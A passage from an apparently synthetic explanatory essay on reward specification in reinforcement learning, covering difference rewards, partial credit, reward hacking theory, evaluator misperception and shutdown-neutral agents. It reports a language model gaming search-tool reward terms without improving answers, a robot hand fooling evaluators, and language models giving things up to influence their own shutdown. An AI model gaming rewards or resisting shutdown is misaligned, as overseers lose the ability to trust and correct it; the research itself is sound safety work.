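For the average, with 0 as the default, the other agents' contributions cancel. The agent receives 1/N for choosing 1 and 0 for choosing 0, for any number of agents N.

Difference rewards are older than deep learning. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) combines them with a basic policy-gradient method and calls the result Dr.Reinforce. Because the default action can be awkward to choose, Dr.Reinforce instead subtracts the average reward over the agent's own possible actions, weighted by the probability its policy gives each one. In the example, this gives +1/(2N) for choosing 1 and −1/(2N) for choosing 0.

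The subtraction provably leaves each agent's expected gradient unchanged. The subtracted term does not depend on what the agent did, so it contributes nothing on average, like the mean reward in the covariance formula. Difference rewards therefore make the gradient estimate less noisy, but they do not remove the saddle in the two-tank game, where the exact gradient is zero.

Dr.Reinforce needs the reward formula, or a simulator that can replay a step with one action changed. At least one is usually available for hand-designed rewards. When neither is, Castellini and colleagues train a network to predict the reward. An earlier method, COMA, takes the difference between learned long-run values, which are harder to learn than rewards because the training targets shift as the estimates improve. Castellini and colleagues' methods outperformed other multi-agent policy-gradient methods, most clearly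 with larger teams.

The noise cancels completely in the example only because the agents' contributions are added together. Suppose instead that 101 agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the reward −|average − 0.5|. Choosing 1 rather than 0 then raises the reward by 1/101 if fewer than 50 of the others chose 1, lowers it by the same amount if more than 50 did, and leaves it unchanged if exactly 50 did. The difference reward is correct every time, but its sign depends on what the other agents chose.

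Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, argue that methods of this kind still leave noise that grows with the team. They write the variance of one agent's gradient estimate as roughly

σ²(own actions) + (N − 1) × σ²(others' actions)

and look for guidance outside the shared reward. Engineers often have a model of how an efficient system should look, such as a queueing model that gives balanced workloads for a set of servers. Yang and Liu measure the squared distance between the actual system state and this reference state, then calculate how each agent's action changes that distance. The result tells each agent which way to push. They combine it with the ordinary gradient in the proportions α and 1 − α.

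If four agents controlled one tank each and the reference was (1, 2, 3, 4), the reward would push the agent whose tank stood at 4 instead of 1 to lower its level, whatever the other three did. If the reference was only a mean of 2.5, the reward would not push any agent at (4, 3, 2, 1), because the mean there is already 2.5. The reference therefore has to specify a level for each tank.

Yang and Liu prove that the method reduces the variance from order N to a constant. The ordinary gradient still gets noisier as the team grows, so the reference must be given more weight to keep the total variance constant. They also prove that the combined gradient is zero at exactly the same policies as the ordinary one, provided the policies are flexible enough, the reference does not depend on them, and moving towards it always improves performance. The last condition matters most, because a misleading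 reference would pull every agent in the wrong direction with very little noise. In tests on cloud scheduling and power dispatch, training converged within ten episodes on average for teams of up to 1,500 agents.

A team that gets a single reward at the end of a run has to divide the credit over time as well as among its agents. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, train a network to split the final reward among agents and time steps, with shares that add up to the whole. Agents trained this way learned faster than with two earlier redistribution methods in simulated combat and football. The method draws on the result that giving each agent its own potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, meaning the sets of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. But redistribution can only divide the reward that the team received, so if two outcomes earn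 the same total, splitting it does not show which one the designer wanted.

### Partial credit and how agents exploit it

Partial credit is a simpler way to make rewards vary. The designer could score the final state by the share of tanks at their own target level, instead of giving 1 for the target and 0 for everything else. The state (1, 2, 4, 3) would earn 0.5 and (4, 3, 2, 1) would earn 0. Runs that end in different orders could then earn different rewards for a policy-gradient learner to compare.

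If the agent receives this score at every step and the run ends at the target, it can get more reward by leaving the last tank wrong forever than by fixing it. An agent that stays at (1, 2, 3, 5) receives 0.75 per step, a discounted total of 7.5 with γ = 0.9, whereas finishing gives it 1.

Verma recommends partial credit when a language model produces too many groups with identical rewards, and tried it on a task that involved answering questions with a search tool. The main reward was F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. Verma added a reward for answers supported by the retrieved text and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. The total reward was a weighted sum of these terms.

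The share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, even though the training score, at about 0.50, made the run look healthy. The model had learned to earn points for good search habits without getting more answers right. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting answers off and doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

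Changing the weights would not have closed the loophole, since the model could still collect the extra points without a correct answer. Verma multiplied them by a gate that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (extra rewards − penalties)

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. The gate is therefore 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that this stopped the exploitation. Training with F1 alone also collapsed, at around step 600, so the extra terms were useful once the model could no longer earn them separately.

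The gate creates a new tie because every answer with an F1 of 0 gets a reward of 0, however many searches the model made. On a task where nearly all answers score 0, whole groups again get the same reward and the gradient vanishes. Verma advises starting with supervised training or easier problems in that situation. The gate also doesn't prevent F1 from rewarding an answer that repeats the right words without answering the question.

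### How designers go wrong

Mistakes of this kind are common even among specialists. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent had to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. Participants wrote the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

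Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward whose optimal policy failed the task for at least one placement of food and water. Most (83%) had ranked the four conditions by how good they seemed and assigned numbers to match. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative numbers for the rest. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks reasonable. Like the tank agent that stops at (1, 2, 3, 5), the agent collects a modest reward at every step instead of completing the task. This happens because the participants judged each state on its own and didn't account for the algorithm adding up rewards over the whole run.

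Nearly all participants (97%) added guidance to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from a plain reward for not being hungry. Many also fitted the reward to the algorithm they were using. Among the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier placements, 15 had discarded a reward that performed much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

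Before working with participants, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards. The ranking of the rewards at one discount factor was almost unrelated to their ranking at another. An agent that learns quickly from a reward in one setting may therefore learn badly from it after a routine change to the training code, and a designer who tunes by trial and error will not see this. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

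*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions. One is to choose two complete runs whose ranking people would agree on and compare their returns. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. The crash earned more under seven of the nine published rewards that they could evaluate. The equivalent check for the tanks would compare a run that ends at (1, 2, 3, 4) with one that ends at (4, 3, 2, 1). The mean-level reward fails this check because it can give both runs the same return.

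Another check is for missing attributes, since an outcome that the reward does not measure cannot affect it. A third check is for unsafe shaping. Of the 19 driving papers in the survey, 13 clearly included rewards for driving habits such as staying near the centre of the lane. Knox and colleagues examined eight of these papers closely, and none described its shaping separately from the true goal or discussed whether the shaping preserved the optimal policies.

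They recommend writing down the goal and the shaping part separately and reporting the return for each. Designers can then tune the shaping part by trial and error, because it belongs to the training method. They would let designers revise the goal after watching a trained agent only if watching it changed the designers' understanding of what they wanted.

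## What an invariant reward leaves unspecified

If several outcomes share the maximum reward and the designer wants only one of them, factors other than the designer's goal will determine which one results.

### Small terms decide ties

Suppose an agent distributes welfare between two people, and its reward is their average welfare minus the cost of producing it. It can give them 50 each at a cost of 1, or give one 100 and the other nothing at a cost of 0.99. The average is 50 either way, so the rewards are 49 and 49.01, and an optimal agent chooses the unequal split. It would do the same if the costs differed by only a millionth.

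More training makes this choice more likely. If the policy has one logit for each option, starts at 50–50 and follows exact gradients, the time it needs to choose the higher-reward option 99% of the time is inversely proportional to the difference in reward. It needs about 54 time units for a difference of 1 and about 5,400 for a difference of 0.01. A designer who tested the agent early would see it split the welfare equally about half the time.

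Small penalties also break the ties between ways of draining the tanks from (9, 9, 9, 9). If lowering tank 1 incurs a penalty of 0.001, lowering tank 2 a penalty of 0.002, and so on, the only optimal result under the mean-level reward is (0, 0, 1, 9), because it uses the pumps with the smallest penalties.

Terms that developers add to help training also affect how the agent chooses between tied or nearly tied options. An entropy bonus of strength 0.1 would make the agent choose (100, 0) only about 52% of the time, since the bonus outweighs the small saving. A KL penalty keeps the starting policy's odds between exactly tied options.

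A small correction is enough if it measures the right thing. For example, a penalty of 0.001 for each unit of difference between the two people's shares would reduce the reward for the unequal split by 0.1, ten times what that split saves.

### Rewards computed from observations

Many agents are rewarded for what their sensors show. Turner (2019), in *What You See Isn’t Always What You Want*, imagines an ideal reward of this kind that gives each camera image the rating a moral and intelligent person would reach after long reflection. Even that person could not rate some images properly, because a black image is compatible with many situations and a picture of people dying may be real or edited. All states of the world that produce the same image get the same reward.

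The agent's behaviour then depends on which of these states it can reach. A reward for blue pixels might lead it to look at blue objects, or to fill its view with solid blue if it can. In an example from a summary in the essay's comments, an agent should gather all the blue blocks in a room. Rewarding blue in its view might work if the agent can only move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint. Turner concludes that alignment is "a property of a reward function in an environment".

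A reward that looks inadequate can also be sufficient if the dynamics limit which states the agent can reach. If the tanks start at (0, 1, 2, 3) and the agent has only the valve that moves all four levels together, (1, 2, 3, 4) is the only reachable state with a mean of 2.5. The mean-level reward, which left 282 states tied when the agent had nine actions, therefore specifies the goal completely.

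Turner's argument assumes that the agent is farsighted and sees only part of the world, and that the reward depends on one observation at a time. Basing the reward on a few recent observations together would not help much, but very rich observations probably would. In a finite, deterministic environment where the agent sees the full state, some reward makes only the desired policy optimal. The argument also does not cover methods in which people compare whole sequences of observations.

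The essay supports the conclusion that nobody can tell from its formula alone whether an observation-based reward is safe, but it does not prove that every such reward must fail in the real world. One commenter proposes rewarding states of the agent's internal model of the world instead of its observations. Turner replies that an agent rewarded for diamonds, for example, would produce real ones only if its model had a very exact concept of a diamond.

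### Features that the reward omits

When a reward omits a feature, the agent may leave that feature worse off than chance would. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied rewards that depend on only some of the features that matter. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) reports their finding that optimising such a reward can make the true reward arbitrarily low. The result assumes decreasing marginal utility (each further unit of a feature is worth less than the last) and increasing opportunity cost (each further unit requires a larger sacrifice elsewhere).

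An example shows why these assumptions matter. Suppose the true reward is ln a + ln b, where a and b are the amounts of two goods, and limited resources require a² + b² = 200. The best choice is a = b = 10, with a true reward of about 4.6. If the designer rewards only a, the agent keeps converting b into a. Raising a from 10 to 10.14 lowers b by about 0.14, but raising a from 14 to 14.14 lowers b by about 1.75. As b approaches 0, its logarithm falls without limit, so the true reward does too.

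The reward here does not depend on b, just as the tank reward does not depend on order. But b competes with a for resources, so every increase in the reward reduces b. In the tank problem, correcting the order also lowers the reward temporarily, but reaching a mean of 2.5 from (9, 9, 9, 9) does not require the wrong order.

### From ties to reward hacking

An invariant reward might seem to make only a mild mistake, since it merges outcomes without reversing any preference between them. Skalse and colleagues give definitions that make it possible to test this. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

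J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ is the expected return under the true reward, and J₂ is the expected return under the proxy, the reward that the agent optimises. A tie alone does not count as hacking. A proxy is called a simplification if it turns some strict preferences into ties but never reverses a preference or separates a tie.

Their main example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. Suppose the true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each. The proxy is invariant under swapping rooms, yet it is unhackable because no smaller set of rooms is worth more than a larger one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy becomes hackable because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

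The effect of omitting rooms also varies. If all three rooms are worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together.

In the tank example, suppose the designer prefers states with a smaller total distance from (1, 2, 3, 4). The state (1, 2, 3, 5) is one unit away and (4, 3, 2, 1) is eight units away. The mean-level reward gives the first state −0.25 and the second 0, the same as (1, 2, 3, 4), so it ranks the worse state higher.

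Skalse and colleagues prove that reward hacking is hard to avoid once the agent can use random policies. If two rewards are unhackable over all such policies, and neither gives every policy the same return, they rank all policies identically. The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a sum of rewards, weighted by how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there.

A non-constant invariant reward is therefore hackable whenever two policies earn the same reward but differ in how well they meet the goal. For example, if only the final state is scored, a policy that always ends at the target (1, 2, 3, 4) and one that always ends at (4, 3, 2, 1) both average 0 under the mean-level reward. If the first policy instead ends at (9, 9, 9, 9) once in 100 runs, its average falls to −0.065. The reward then ranks it below the second policy, which always gets the order wrong, even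 though the first still reaches the target 99% of the time.

The problem remains even if we consider only policies close to the proxy's optimum, or only nearly deterministic policies. But for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, non-trivial unhackable pairs of reward functions exist whenever the policies do not all behave alike.

The definition is strict, because a single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable even if training never comes near that pair. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so a proxy that ignores climate change is less worrying than the definition suggests. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

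### The same blindness in learned rewards

Learning the reward from people's feedback does not by itself recover a lost distinction. If the evaluators see only a gauge of the mean level, they will rate (1, 2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 2, 1) the same, and more ratings will not help.

Evaluators who see everything may still leave part of the reward undetermined. In their 2023 work on partial identifiability, Skalse and colleagues represent a data source as a function f of the true reward R. Even with unlimited data, a learning algorithm could settle on any reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R). This ambiguity is harmless for a particular purpose if all such rewards give the same result.

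| Data, in unlimited amounts | What remains undetermined | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations that use every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Demonstrations by an expert who makes costlier mistakes less often | Potential-based shaping; shifts of reward between an action's possible next states that keep its average | Yes |
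| Comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, with more errors when the returns are close | Rewards for impossible transitions | Yes |
| The same comparisons without errors | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments more | Not always |

Error-free comparisons reveal less than comparisons with errors, because the frequency of errors depends on the size of the preference. Suppose outcomes A and C have rewards of 1 and 0, and B's reward is in between. Error-free comparisons always rank them A, B, C, so they cannot show whether B is better than a coin toss between A and C. Under the usual logistic model of errors, an evaluator chooses A over B about 71% of the time if B's reward is 0.1, and about 52% of the time if it is 0.9.

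A reward that is good enough in one environment can fail in another. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability during training, and its average reward is 5. From some kinds of data, we cannot tell whether the rewards for the two states are 5 and 5 or 1,000 and −990. If the first state's probability rises to 0.9 after training, the average stays at 5 for the first pair of rewards but rises to 801 for the second.

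Skalse and colleagues prove that, for such data, the learned reward can imply any average reward for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. The theorem requires rewards that can depend on the next state. The result supports Turner's point about hand-designed rewards, because data that are sufficient under one set of dynamics can be useless under another.

### What evaluators believe they saw

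Evaluators may also misunderstand what they see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which evaluators watched a simulated robot hand try to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had succeeded and rewarded it.

Lang and Forré propose modelling the evaluator's beliefs, so that a learning algorithm can interpret the feedback as a response to what the evaluator thought had happened. They assume that the evaluator assigns a fixed value to each feature of the agent's behaviour. The true return is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly each feature is present, while the feedback weights them by how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present. The remaining ambiguity consists of changes to the values that would alter true returns without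 altering any feedback.

In their example, a person rates four pieces of code for security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece contains a security flaw, but the person doesn't notice it and sees none in the others. The ratings are therefore consistent with the person assigning any value to security flaws, even a positive one. Adding a fifth piece with a security flaw that the person does notice removes the ambiguity, even though the person still misses the first flaw, provided that the algorithm knows what the person believed.

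In another example, Lang and Forré use symmetry to recover missing information. A hand and a button occupy a two-by-two grid, and the hand should press when it is over the button. The evaluator sees the grid from below and can tell left from right but not top from bottom. The evaluator also sees presses, but not the commands that move the hand. Lang and Forré assume that only presses can earn a reward and that the evaluator doesn't care how the scene is oriented.

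Rotations and reflections of the square reduce the 16 states to three cases: the hand is over the button, beside it, or diagonally opposite it. One observed sequence fits only diagonal presses, so the feedback on it determines the value of a diagonal press. Other sequences then determine the values of presses beside the button and over it, so the feedback identifies the return function completely.

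Without the assumption about orientation, different rewards can produce the same feedback. For example, one reward could differ from another by adding 1 for pressing in one arrangement and subtracting 1 for pressing in its top-to-bottom mirror image. These changes cancel in all the feedback because the evaluator considers the two arrangements equally likely whatever they see.

The assumption of symmetry thus supplies information that the observations lack, and it can be wrong. If the evaluator valued a press at 1 in one arrangement and 0 in its mirror image, their feedback would reflect an average of 0.5. An algorithm that assumed symmetry would assign 0.5 to both, and these values would fit the feedback despite being wrong. Lang and Forré present a theory with small examples and leave building accurate belief models for real evaluators to future work.

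### Averaging over people

Developers often pool feedback from many people to train one reward model. Suppose 100 people answer two questions, and 60 of them prefer option A on each. The same 40 people may have been outvoted both times, or 80 people may have been outvoted once each and the other 20 not at all. The pooled totals are identical, but a policy that follows the majority disappoints the same 40 people twice in the first case and nobody more than once in the second.

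The totals stay the same when the answers to each question are shuffled separately, which is more invariance than fairness requires. A reward that adds up each person's results before comparing people can treat everyone alike and still distinguish the cases. *TaxAI* loses similar information by using separate indices for income and wealth.

Pooling people's answers can also hide how much they care. Suppose 90 people value A above B by 0.4, 10 people value B above A by 5, and everyone makes errors according to the same logistic model. About 54% of all answers favour A. A single reward fitted to these answers puts A ahead by 0.16, and an agent that maximises it always chooses A. But the average of people's actual values puts B ahead by 0.14. The strong preferences have little effect on the fitted reward because someone who already chooses B almost every time can hardly choose it more often,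 even if they care much more.

### When the designer wants invariance

Some distinctions should not affect a reward, such as which person has which level of welfare. An impartial reward gives the same score when two people swap their welfare levels, as equality measures based on the Gini index do. The average also gives (50, 50) and (100, 0) the same score, but impartiality does not require that tie, because swapping the two people does not turn one split into the other. The sum of the square roots of their welfare is just as impartial, and it is 14.1 for the equal split and 10 for the unequal one. A designer who objects to the average because it ignores inequality can therefore replace it with another impartial reward.

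An agent's behaviour also should not depend on arbitrary labels and units, such as how an engineer numbers the tanks in the software or whether the levels are recorded in gallons or litres. The coefficient of variation is unaffected by a change of units, but it also stays the same when the water in every tank actually doubles. Dividing each level by its tank's capacity avoids this problem, because a change of units scales both numbers and leaves their ratio the same, while extra water raises only the level.

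### Rewards that make an agent neutral about shutdown

Some researchers want agents to be indifferent to how long they run, so that the agents have no reason to resist shutdown. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. They say an agent prefers one option if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

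Their agents collect coins in small grids. Each grid has a button that postpones the end of the run, so the agent can choose between a short run and a long one. It plays the same grid many times in a series, without knowing how often it has played or what it chose before. On the ith run, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

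Dividing by m gives the best short run and the best long run the same reward before the factor with λ applies. This tie alone would not make the agent neutral, because policy-gradient training tends to strengthen whichever tied option is already more likely. The factor with λ counteracts this tendency by reducing the reward for lengths the agent has chosen often. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, repeating the first run's length on the second run multiplies the reward by 0.95, while switching multiplies it by 1.05. Because the agent does not remember its choices, it cannot deliberately alternate, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time.

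Thornley and colleagues measure neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even choice between two lengths. They measure usefulness as the share of available coins it collects, given the length it chose. In their main grid, ten agents with this reward averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. Ten agents with an ordinary coin reward averaged 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. The two groups learned to collect coins about equally fast.

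The tie between lengths did not have to be exact. In a separate grid, Thornley and colleagues stopped dividing by m and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so the agent chose the less likely length at least 11% of the time.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the tests to neural networks, using grids that the agents had not seen in training. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. The PPO agents scored 0.75 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness, and the A2C agents scored 0.77 and 0.75. They were 11% and 18% more useful, respectively, than agents trained on ordinary coin rewards. Adding rotated and reflected copies of the training grids greatly improved the results. A language model that chose between written descriptions of plans scored 0.96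 for neutrality and 1.0 for usefulness.

The purpose of choosing lengths at random is to produce an agent that will not give something up to influence when it shuts down. In a later version of the study, Cullen and colleagues tested this directly on two language models. Training greatly reduced the average probability that the model would give something up to influence shutdown, from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model, but left it far from zero in both.

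In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutrality can make an agent forgo a lot of value. If a long run offers many more coins than a short one, a neutral agent still chooses the short run half the time, and the loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. For example, if the best short run collects 1 coin and the best long run 100, a neutral agent averages 50.5 coins and still scores 1.0 for usefulness. Thorstad also argues that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown rests on assumptions that need more support, so neutrality may not be worth the loss.

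Cullen and colleagues accept that expected coins would be a more natural measure, but an agent that maximised them would always choose the longer run, which is the preference they want to prevent. They also expect agents to behave differently outside the grids, where most actions leave many run lengths possible. Under further conditions, theory predicts that such an agent would choose whichever action does best across the possible lengths, as if it could not affect their probabilities, rather than pick actions at random. It would still give up any benefit that depended on making its run longer. Thornley and colleagues call the argument for this prediction plausible but somewhat speculative.

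### When symmetry is a specification error

In the shutdown experiments, the designers want the reward to treat trajectories of different lengths alike, so its symmetry is part of the specification. Symmetry is an error only if one available behaviour serves the intended goal better than another but does not earn more total reward under the actual dynamics.

Whether a tie is an error can therefore depend on what the designer values. A designer who believes only total welfare matters has no reason to object when the agent chooses (100, 0) to save 0.01, but one who cares about equality has reason to.

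Even if the dynamics separate the tied states, the wrong one may have the higher return. Suppose tank 4 leaks one unit per step and each use of a pump subtracts 0.001 from the mean-level reward. To hold the levels at (1, 2, 3, 4), the agent would have to refill tank 4 on every step, for a total discounted penalty of 0.01 when γ = 0.9. It can also keep the mean at 2.5 by letting tank 4 run dry and adding the same amount of water to tank 1. This takes four uses of a pump, for a penalty of about 0.0034, and leaves the tanks at (5, 2, 3, 0).

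Removing the symmetry does not guarantee a better specification. A reward that counted the first person's welfare twice would no longer be invariant under exchanging the two people. But it would favour (100, 0) over (50, 50) even without the saving in cost, only because the designer had listed that person first.
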